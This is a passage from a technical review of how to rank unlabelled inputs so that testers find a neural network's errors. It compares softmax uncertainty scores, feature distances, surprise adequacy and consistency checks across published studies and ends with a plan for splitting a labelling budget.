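| AG News | 85.1 | 84.8 | 84.6 | – | 86.3 |
| DBPedia | 90.7 | 90.4 | 90.0 | – | 95.6 |

Earlier specialised methods were no more consistent than the plain softmax scores. PRIMA beat Gini by 1.7 points on Fashion-MNIST but lost to it by 7.2 on CIFAR-10. Across all 18 clean, corrupted and adversarial test sets, average ranks ranged from 5.8 to 6.7 for the four softmax scores and from 5.8 to 10.7 for six specialised methods.

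Li and colleagues' method had the highest APFD on 14 of the 18 test sets and the second highest on the other four. Its largest gains over Gini on clean data, converted to AUROC, were from 0.91 to 0.96 on DBPedia and from 0.86 to 0.91 on Fashion-MNIST. On attacked Fashion-MNIST and SVHN images, where Gini performed about as well as a random order, it raised the APFD by about 15 points. These are the best results for any remedy here, but they come from the paper that proposes the method. FAST and neighbour smoothing beat Gini in Chen and colleagues' experiments, then mostly lost to it in Li and colleagues' later comparison. Li and colleagues' method needs the training data and access to the network's features, and it took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes per clean test set.

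### Learned combinations of signals

A tester with some labelled data could train a model to weigh several signals. TestRank, for example, links each input to others by their distance in feature space, uses a graph neural network to learn from the known labels among them, and passes the result to a small classifier together with the logits. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, its average coverage on original data was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for random choice and 0.70 for the maximum probability. It did worse than random choice on both CIFAR-100 networks. Hu and colleagues adapted the original code, which may have lowered TestRank's scores.

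Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* experiment is simpler, which makes the failure easier to study. The experiment measured how far an input's features lay from the average features of its predicted class, with each feature divided by its standard deviation. Errors lay farther away on average, at 0.71 against 0.56 for correct predictions. A logistic regression, fitted to 1,000 labelled images that included 76 errors, then combined this distance with the maximum probability and entropy.

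| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.923 | 8 |
| Maximum probability and entropy | 0.924 | – |
| Distance alone | 0.822 | 48 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 |

Adding distance lowered the AUROC by 0.042, with a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049. The experiment used one network trained once, so the interval accounts for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs.

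The result is surprising, because the regression could have given distance a weight of zero. Gogulapati suggests that the fitting objective caused it, since logistic regression is fitted to predict error probabilities well rather than to rank predictions well. After standardisation, confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only about 0.12 standard deviations, although the difference in risk may be large. Ordinary variation in distance easily outweighs this gap and so reorders the confident predictions. This explanation fits the counts in the table, where most of the damage is at the confident end, but Gogulapati did not test it.

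### Agreement under small input changes

Kalita and Singh tested whether fragile predictions are more likely to be wrong. They applied six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same with the average change in the maximum probability.

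On clean data, this score had an AUROC of 0.819 for 16 convolutional networks that were trained on ImageNet and then frozen, with only a new last layer trained for each task. That was 0.057 below the maximum probability's 0.876 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. For networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 the gap was only 0.016, but the maximum probability still did better on average in every group of networks tested.

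Their explanation is that the predicted class changes only if another class's logit reaches the top logit, which requires the two to move by a combined total of at least the gap between them. The vector of logit changes must therefore have a length of at least the gap divided by √2, or about 2.83 for a gap of 4. The original output already contains the gap, so consistency can add information only if the logits move farther for errors than for correct predictions with the same gap. On clean data they hardly do. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

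The same pattern held for confident errors. Among predictions with a maximum probability of at least 0.90, the gap between the top two logits detected errors with an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.692 for the full consistency score and 0.508 for the share of unchanged predictions.

The argument does not hold when the output itself is corrupted, and consistency helped in those cases. On four kinds of noise in the CIFAR-10-C benchmark, it beat the logit gap by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring alone helped more, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753, because it removes part of the noise, and a prediction that then changes probably depended on that noise. On a mix of clean images and images altered by a weak projected gradient descent attack, consistency ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.87, while the maximum probability scored 0.32, far below chance.

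However, a tester has to know in advance which kind of shift to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. On noisy images, it improved the AUROC by 0.13 when the training data included labelled examples of the same noise, but by only 0.009 when it was trained on clean images alone and by 0.002 when it was trained on the other families of corruption. An attacker who knows about the check can also evade it, although in Kalita and Singh's test doing so cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 6%.

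Averaging the outputs for shifted and mirrored copies of an image works better than checking for agreement. On the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the mean output reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single run. In a separate group of 13 networks, it only matched the maximum probability.

### A distance that adds to the maximum probability

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, gives the best evidence for a signal beyond the output probabilities. They argue that most feature distances fail because these distances measure how well an input fits its class along the directions that separate the classes, and the maximum probability already reflects that fit. CANARY therefore discards the directions in which the training features vary most (512 of the 768 in ViT-B/16). In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the input to the 100th nearest correctly classified training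 example of the predicted class.

It then puts both signals on one scale. For each, it computes the share of correctly classified validation images that look more suspicious than the new input. The combined score is

S = w × ln(share for the maximum probability) + (1 − w) × ln(share for the distance)

and the inputs with the lowest S come first. With w = 0.9, an input with shares of 0.50 and 0.01 scores −1.08 and one with shares of 0.40 and 0.50 scores −0.89. The first input goes ahead although the network is more confident about it, because its features are so unusual. The weight w is chosen to maximise AUROC on clean labelled images. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so the maximum probability always dominates. Unlike the standardised values in *ShiftGuard*, these shares also keep confident predictions spread out, which may be one reason that adding distance did no harm here.

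Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks on 77 shifted test sets each, 385 settings in all. CANARY matched or improved on the maximum probability in 382 of them on a version of AURC that allows for the error rate, and in 379 on AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. The settings are far from independent, since 75 of the 77 test sets are artificial corruptions. The gains were also small:

| Network | AUROC on clean data | Shifted data: maximum probability | Shifted data: CANARY |
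|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.87 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.85 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

In the earlier example with 10,000 errors and 10,000 labels, EfficientNet-B4's gain of 0.009 would find roughly 130 extra errors, and ViT-B/16's gain about a dozen. The gain grows as the plain score gets weaker, even within a single design. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training had AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865 on clean data. On shifted data, CANARY added 0.0008 to the first and 0.0042 to the second. On the new photographs of ObjectNet, it added almost nothing to the first and 0.010 to the second.

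Feature distances were unreliable when used without the maximum probability. One nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.49 on ViT-B/16, no better than chance. CANARY also can't detect a confident error whose features are typical of the wrong class, because its position in feature space isn't unusual.

### When a second signal is worth adding

The maximum probability should stay the main score, and a tester should consider adding another signal only when labelled data show that this score ranks errors poorly. Even then, the tester should first try Cattelan and Silva's corrections to the logits, which need no training data and greatly improved the error ranking of the worst ImageNet networks. Shin and Kim did not include these corrections among the 19 methods they compared with CANARY, so their results don't show how much CANARY would add to a network whose output score has already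 been corrected.

If a second signal still looks worth adding, the tester should choose the weight that gives the best ranking, then compare the combined score with the maximum probability on separate labelled data. *ShiftGuard* shows that adding an informative signal can make the ranking worse if the combination is badly fitted.

Known noise and suspected attacks are exceptions, because confidence is misleading there and blurring or consistency checks add new information. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that a tester who has the training data and can read the network's features may gain from using neighbour densities even on clean data, most clearly on DBPedia.

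For confident errors that look typical of the wrong class, the remaining option is to label some confident predictions at random. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, random selection found 9% of the planted confident errors, while selection by maximum probability found none. On ordinary data, a tester would need to label about 625 of the 5,000 most confident predictions of Gogulapati's classifier to find one error.

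## What error prediction does and does not deliver in testing

Testers label inputs to find many errors, to find distinct faults, to estimate the network's accuracy, or to collect data for retraining. A ranking that puts errors first directly helps testers find many errors. It helps them find distinct faults only if the errors at the top have different causes. It makes accuracy estimates worse, because a sample full of errors makes the network look far less accurate than it is. For retraining, the ranking's value depends on how much the network can still learn from its errors.

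In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods on all four aims. They used 13 networks: three small digit classifiers for MNIST, two Android malware detectors, four classifiers of IMDb film reviews, and four networks that predict a car's steering angle from a camera image. They tested the methods in 30 settings, 13 with original test sets and 17 with shifted ones. In each setting, they used each method to select 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs to label. The published figures are averages over these four sizes, with a mean of 125 labels.

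Gini and entropy need class probabilities, which the steering networks don't produce, so the table covers only the 22 classification settings. The errors and clusters for random choice are calculated from the results for those settings, because the published averages also include the steering networks.

| Method | Errors in 125 labels | Clusters of similar errors | Accuracy estimate off by |
|---|---|---|---|
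| Random choice | 15.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 points |
| Gini | 59.1 | 6.9 | 35.9 points |
| Entropy | 58.6 | 7.1 | 35.5 points |
| Distance-based surprise | 105.1 | 10.2 | 73.1 points |

For the steering networks, an error is a steering angle that is off by more than a threshold, and the error count is an average over 11 thresholds. Neuron coverage found the most errors on these networks, 66 compared with 38 for random choice. On the classification settings it found only about 9, fewer than random choice did.

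### Finding many errors, and the limit at the top of the list

With Gini, testers found nearly four times as many errors as with random choice, but more than half of their labels went to correct predictions. Some test sets had too few errors to fill the budget. LeNet-5, the most accurate digit network, makes 132 errors on 10,000 images. On average over the four budgets, a perfect ranking would have found 103.5 errors, and Gini found 51, about half as many.

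Some studies instead report the share of all errors that a method finds. Hu and colleagues note in their survey that this measure is misleading when a network makes more errors than there are inputs selected for labeling. One of the film-review networks makes about 3,100 errors on 25,000 reviews, so labeling 125 reviews could reveal at most 4% of the errors.

A more basic limit is that even the most uncertain predictions of a calibrated two-class network are wrong only about half the time (Section 5). A tester who ranks such a network's inputs by any of the softmax scores should therefore expect at most about half of the labels to reveal errors, even at the top of the ranking. This fits well with Gini's results on IMDb film reviews, where errors made up 48% to 55% of its selections across the eight settings, compared with 14% to 31% for random selection. Chance or slightly wrong probabilities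 could explain the values just above half.

With ten classes, the largest probability can be as low as 0.1, so the limit on the share of errors is 90%. In practice, an uncertain digit classifier usually divides most of the probability between two digits, and the share of errors is much lower. On the original MNIST images, 41% to 55% of the images selected by Gini were misclassified.

An AUROC for the whole list does not show this limit. Suppose a calibrated two-class network processes 10,000 inputs. It assigns a probability of 1 to 9,000 predictions, all of them right, and 0.5 to the other 1,000, of which 500 are wrong. The AUROC is 0.97, but a tester who can label 125 inputs finds only about 62 errors. Now suppose a different score ranks 470 of the 500 errors first and scatters the other 30 evenly through the rest. Its AUROC is also 0.97, but the tester finds 125 errors with the same number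 of labels. A tester with a small budget should therefore check the share of errors among the first inputs labeled as well as the AUROC.

### Why studies disagree about surprise

Zhang and colleagues recommend distance-based surprise adequacy because it found far more errors than Gini in their study. Earlier studies had found it much weaker. In the first version of Ma and colleagues' paper, it had almost no correlation with errors. It also ranked errors less well than Gini on all four of Weiss and Tonella's datasets, and its AUROC on IMDb was about 0.69.

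The difference in budget could explain part of the conflict. Weiss and Tonella scored the whole list, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first 50 to 200 inputs. In an extra experiment on one of the film-review networks, Zhang and colleagues used budgets of 500 to 1,000 labels. Ranking by surprise then exposed 610 errors in an average of 750 labels, compared with 356 for Gini. If the other reviews were in random order, the AUROC of the surprise ranking would be only about 0.60. Weiss and Tonella's 0.69 is therefore compatible with a very high share of errors at the top, and both findings could be right.

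The implementations also differ. The first version of Ma and colleagues' paper used a different formula (Section 3) and defined the score over all the network's neurons. Other researchers usually use one layer, and according to *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021), the choice of layer can change the results greatly. Zhang and colleagues leave most details of their implementation to an online repository.

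Neither point fully explains how well surprise did on two-class problems. Of the inputs it selected, 93% to 99% were errors on the film reviews and 94% to 100% on the five shifted malware sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the score detecting inputs close to the class boundary. But a network is wrong only about half the time at a well-placed boundary, so to reach 99% the score would have to select inputs that lie clearly on the wrong side.

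If a score picked out inputs that the network mostly gets wrong, a developer could improve the network without any labels by reversing its answers on those inputs. Reversing its answers on the 750 film reviews in the extra experiment would correct 610 predictions and make 140 wrong, raising accuracy by about 1.9 points. Such a gain is possible, because distances to training examples carry information that the output lacks, but it would be a notable result in its own right.

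Another possibility is that the calculation used each test input's true class instead of the predicted one. Suppose a negative review lies among the positive ones in feature space and the network calls it positive. The nearest positive training example is 1 unit away, the nearest negative one is 8 units away, and the two examples are 8 units apart. The score is the input's distance to the nearest example of its predicted or true class, divided by the distance between the two examples. It is 1/8, or 0.125, with the predicted class and 8/8, or 1, with the true class. A correctly classified positive review in the same place would score 0.125 either way. A score based on the true class would therefore pick out errors very well, but it requires the label that the tester is trying to avoid paying for.

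Kim and colleagues and *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* both define the measure with the predicted class. Zhang and colleagues don't state which class they used. Their digit results give some reason to doubt that they used the true class, since surprise found fewer errors than Gini on one of the three original MNIST networks (45 against 69) and only somewhat more on the other two.

Testers can check the surprise score on their own data by computing it with the predicted class, labelling the 50 inputs it ranks first, and comparing the number of errors with that among the 50 ranked first by maximum probability. Surprise took about 12 times as much computing time as Gini in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, and it requires the training data.

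### Errors and distinct faults

A hundred errors may all come from one weakness, such as confusing sandals with sneakers, in which case a developer learns little more from the hundredth than from the tenth. To count faults, Zhang and colleagues clustered the errors that each method found and counted each cluster as one fault. They first converted each error into features, using a pretrained network for images and reviews and a hidden layer of a malware detector for apps. They then used UMAP to reduce the features to a few dimensions while keeping similar inputs close together. Finally, they used DBSCAN, which forms a cluster wherever enough points lie near each other and treats isolated points as noise.

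To check whether clusters correspond to faults, they retrained a network on 85% of the errors in one cluster and tested it on the other 15% and on the remaining clusters. They did this for three clusters per dataset. On average, retraining corrected 67% to 87% of held-back errors in the same cluster, depending on the dataset, and 16% to 32% of errors in other clusters. They concluded that each cluster represents a unique fault.

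The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that errors on similar inputs can often be repaired together. A network would probably learn most about inputs that resemble its new training examples, whether or not the errors had the same cause. For images and reviews, the features used for clustering also came from a separate network, so the clusters group similar inputs but don't show what went wrong inside the network under test.

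On the 22 classification settings, Gini found 3.8 times as many errors as random choice but only about 2.5 times as many clusters, so some of the extra errors were repeats of the same kind. On the four original film-review settings, Gini found about three times as many errors as random choice (about 64 versus 20) but no more kinds of error (2.7 clusters versus 3.4).

For film reviews, a method called DAT did best at finding errors from many different clusters. It ranks the inputs that resemble the training data by Gini and picks at random among the rest. On the four original sets it found only about 33 errors, but they fell into about 7 clusters. With budgets of 500 to 1,000 labels, DAT found 193 errors in 16.7 clusters, while Gini found 356 errors in 2.3 clusters.

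These cluster counts are rough. When a method finds only a few errors, they may all be isolated, so DBSCAN reports no clusters. When it finds many, the new errors can fill the space between two clusters and merge them, so the count can fall as the number of errors rises. Some published values also can't be right. For one malware detector, a method that found no errors at any budget has an average of 5.25 clusters. The counts for corrupted reviews and customer reviews are identical for all 15 methods, which suggests a copying mistake. Leaving out the malware setting barely changes the averages for Gini and random choice, but small differences between methods are still not very reliable.

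### Estimating accuracy

The simplest estimate of a network's accuracy is the share of labelled inputs it gets right, which works if the inputs are a random sample. With 125 randomly chosen inputs and an error rate of 12%, the estimate would be off by about 2.3 percentage points on average, close to the 2.0 points that Zhang and colleagues measured.

If testers choose inputs by ranking them, their estimate of the model's accuracy gets worse as the ranking gets better at finding errors. LeNet-5 classifies 98.7% of the MNIST test images correctly, but it misclassified about 41% of the images selected by Gini, which gave an accuracy estimate of only about 58%. Surprise found the most errors of any method and gave the worst accuracy estimates, off by 73 points on average. More labels helped little. With 500 to 1,000 labels on film reviews, the estimate from Gini's selection was still off by 32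 points, compared with 1.3 for random selection.

Statisticians can correct for a sample that deliberately includes too many errors by giving more weight to the inputs that were less likely to be chosen. This requires knowing each input's chance of selection, and that chance must never be zero. Labelling only the top of a ranked list breaks the second condition because the inputs further down have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

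DeepEST, one of the methods compared, samples adaptively to both find errors and estimate accuracy. Its estimates for classifiers were off by 22.7 points. Zhang and colleagues calculated every estimate from the selected inputs alone, and their definition mentions no weights. If they used no weights for DeepEST either, the result shows that its sample contains many errors but does not show how accurate a weighted estimate would be.

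### Choosing data for retraining

Training a network on an input it gets wrong should improve it more than training it on one it already gets right. The three studies that tested this idea for uncertainty scores reached different results, partly because their experiments differed so much.

Ma and colleagues started with networks trained on 10,000 randomly chosen images. In each round they added the 5,000 remaining images with the highest uncertainty, trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data), and measured accuracy on separate test images. They reported medians over five runs. After three rounds, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST had risen by 2.2 points with the uncertainty scores and 1.5 points with random choice. On CIFAR-10 the gains were about 8 points with the uncertainty scores and 7 points with random choice. Breaking ties between dropout scores with the maximum probability raised the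 Fashion-MNIST gain to 2.7 points. The paper's claim of up to 80% more gain than random choice comes from this result.

Weiss and Tonella started with fully trained networks. They split each test set in two, selected new training data from one part and measured accuracy on the other. They added a number of inputs equal to 20% of the clean data in the first part, which is at most 2,000 images for the datasets with 10,000 test images. The table gives the gains in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over 100 networks. The mixed sets combine clean and corrupted inputs.

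| Dataset | Clean: gain from random choice | Clean: Gini's extra gain | Mixed: gain from random choice | Mixed: Gini's extra gain | Mixed: surprise's extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.03 | 0.12 | 3.03 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| IMDb | 0.23 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

On clean data, every method improved accuracy by almost nothing. On the mixed sets, the accuracy gain from Gini was a third to three-fifths larger than the gain from random choice, but the difference was at most 1.3 percentage points. Some coverage methods did worse than random choice. Weiss and Tonella found no significant differences among the uncertainty scores and distance-based surprise, and concluded that chance in training strongly affects the final accuracy.

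Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order. On 20 of the 22 classification settings (all except corrupted MNIST and label-shifted IMDb), random choice raised accuracy by an average of 4.27 points, while Gini raised it by 3.63. Random choice was ahead in 16 of the 20. They added 50 to 200 inputs, a tiny amount compared with the original training data. For MNIST and IMDb, they retrained on the old and new data together. They retrained the malware detectors on the new inputs alone, because this had worked better in a preliminary test.

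Their way of measuring the gain also puts a good error ranking at a disadvantage. They measured accuracy on the test inputs that a method had not selected, before and after retraining. Gini selects many of the errors, so fewer remain for retraining to correct. For LeNet-5, about 131 errors remained after random selection but only about 81 after Gini. Retraining then raised accuracy by 0.96 points with random selection and 0.45 points with Gini, but both retrained networks got about 0.37% of the remaining images wrong.

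This doesn't prove that the retrained networks were equally good, because Gini had already taken out many of the difficult images, so the two sets of remaining images are not equally hard. But the effect could explain up to about half of the average gap of 0.64 points. The rest comes from two settings, MNIST with adversarial images and a separate collection of malware. On the other 18, the two methods did about equally well. The extra experiment with 500 to 1,000 film reviews shows the same pattern. Random choice gained 4.5 points and Gini 3.4, but both networks ended up with an error rate of about 7.9% on the remaining reviews.

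Ma and colleagues, like Weiss and Tonella, tested on separate data, so their results are the better evidence that uncertain inputs can be more useful than random ones. Those results apply when the tester adds thousands of inputs to the training data of a network that still has much to learn, or at least a thousand or so from data that have shifted. Batch size alone may not explain why Zhang and colleagues found otherwise, since the uncertainty scores in their experiment fell further behind other methods as the budget grew from 50 to 200.

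Retraining on a batch made up almost entirely of errors can also lower accuracy. For the malware detector on apps from 2019, every input that the surprise score selected was an error, and retraining on those inputs alone lowered accuracy by 27.9 points, while retraining on randomly chosen inputs raised it by 0.76. The detector probably adjusted to a few unusual apps and lost much of what it had learned about ordinary ones. Methods that select varied inputs did best in Zhang and colleagues' classification settings, with average gains of 4.1 to 4.4 points, but their advantage over random choice was small. When the aim is retraining, a tester who can label only a few hundred inputs has little reason to expect more from an uncertainty ranking than from a random sample.

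### A plan for 500 labels

Suppose a tester has 10,000 unlabelled inputs and can pay for 500 labels. Labelling the 500 most uncertain inputs would reveal many errors but give no usable estimate of accuracy. A random sample of 500 would give a good estimate but reveal few errors. The tester can get some of both by using part of the labels on the most uncertain inputs and the rest on a random sample of the remaining inputs.

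The number of errors in the ranked part is then known exactly, and only the rest needs an estimate:

estimated error rate = (errors in the ranked part + number of other inputs × share of errors in the random part) / number of all inputs

For example, the tester labels the top 300 and finds 150 errors, then labels 200 of the other 9,700 at random and finds 13, or 6.5%. The estimated error rate is (150 + 9,700 × 0.065)/10,000, or 7.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 11%. Treating all 500 labels as one sample would give 163/500, or 33%.

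The next table compares ways to split the budget. It assumes that the true error rate is 8% and that half of the ranked labels reveal errors, which is about what Gini achieved on MNIST and on film reviews. The share was only about 30% for the two malware detectors on their original data.

| Ranked labels | Random labels | Errors found | 95% margin on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 250 | no estimate |
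| 400 | 100 | 206 | ±4.6 points |
| 300 | 200 | 163 | ±3.4 points |
| 200 | 300 | 121 | ±2.9 points |
| 0 | 500 | 40 | ±2.4 points |

The split of 300 and 200 is a reasonable default. A tester who has to report accuracy to a customer or regulator should move more labels to the random part. One who already has a good accuracy estimate from similar data can move more to the ranked part.

The tester should label the ranked inputs in batches and look for clusters of errors before the budget runs out. The first 150 ranked inputs should include about 75 errors. Counting these by true and predicted class takes a few minutes and often shows whether one confusion dominates. A tester who has the tools can also group them by features, as Zhang and colleagues did. If 40 of the 75 errors are sandals that the network took for sneakers, the tester can skip further inputs for which these are the two most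 probable classes and move down the list. This needs no new labels, because the network's output already gives both classes. The formula for the error rate still holds as long as the tester draws the random inputs from everything outside the chosen set, including the skipped inputs.

If the model is wrong on fewer than about 20% of the first 50 inputs labeled from the ranking, and its error rate on the randomly chosen inputs is similar, the ranking isn't working on these data. The remaining labels are then better used on inputs chosen at random or by another score.

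The random part also helps check what the ranking misses. Its 13 or so errors will include some where the network gave its wrong answer a high probability. If several of them don't resemble any cluster from the ranked part, the network has faults that ranking by uncertainty doesn't uncover, and the tester should choose more of the inputs to label at random.

If the developers retrain the network, they should keep the 200 random inputs out of the training data so that they can compare the old and new networks on them. That comparison will show a serious loss of accuracy but not a small gain, since one percentage point is only two inputs out of 200. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 4% of inputs, the tester needs about 1,600 random labels for a one-point gain to be twice its standard error.
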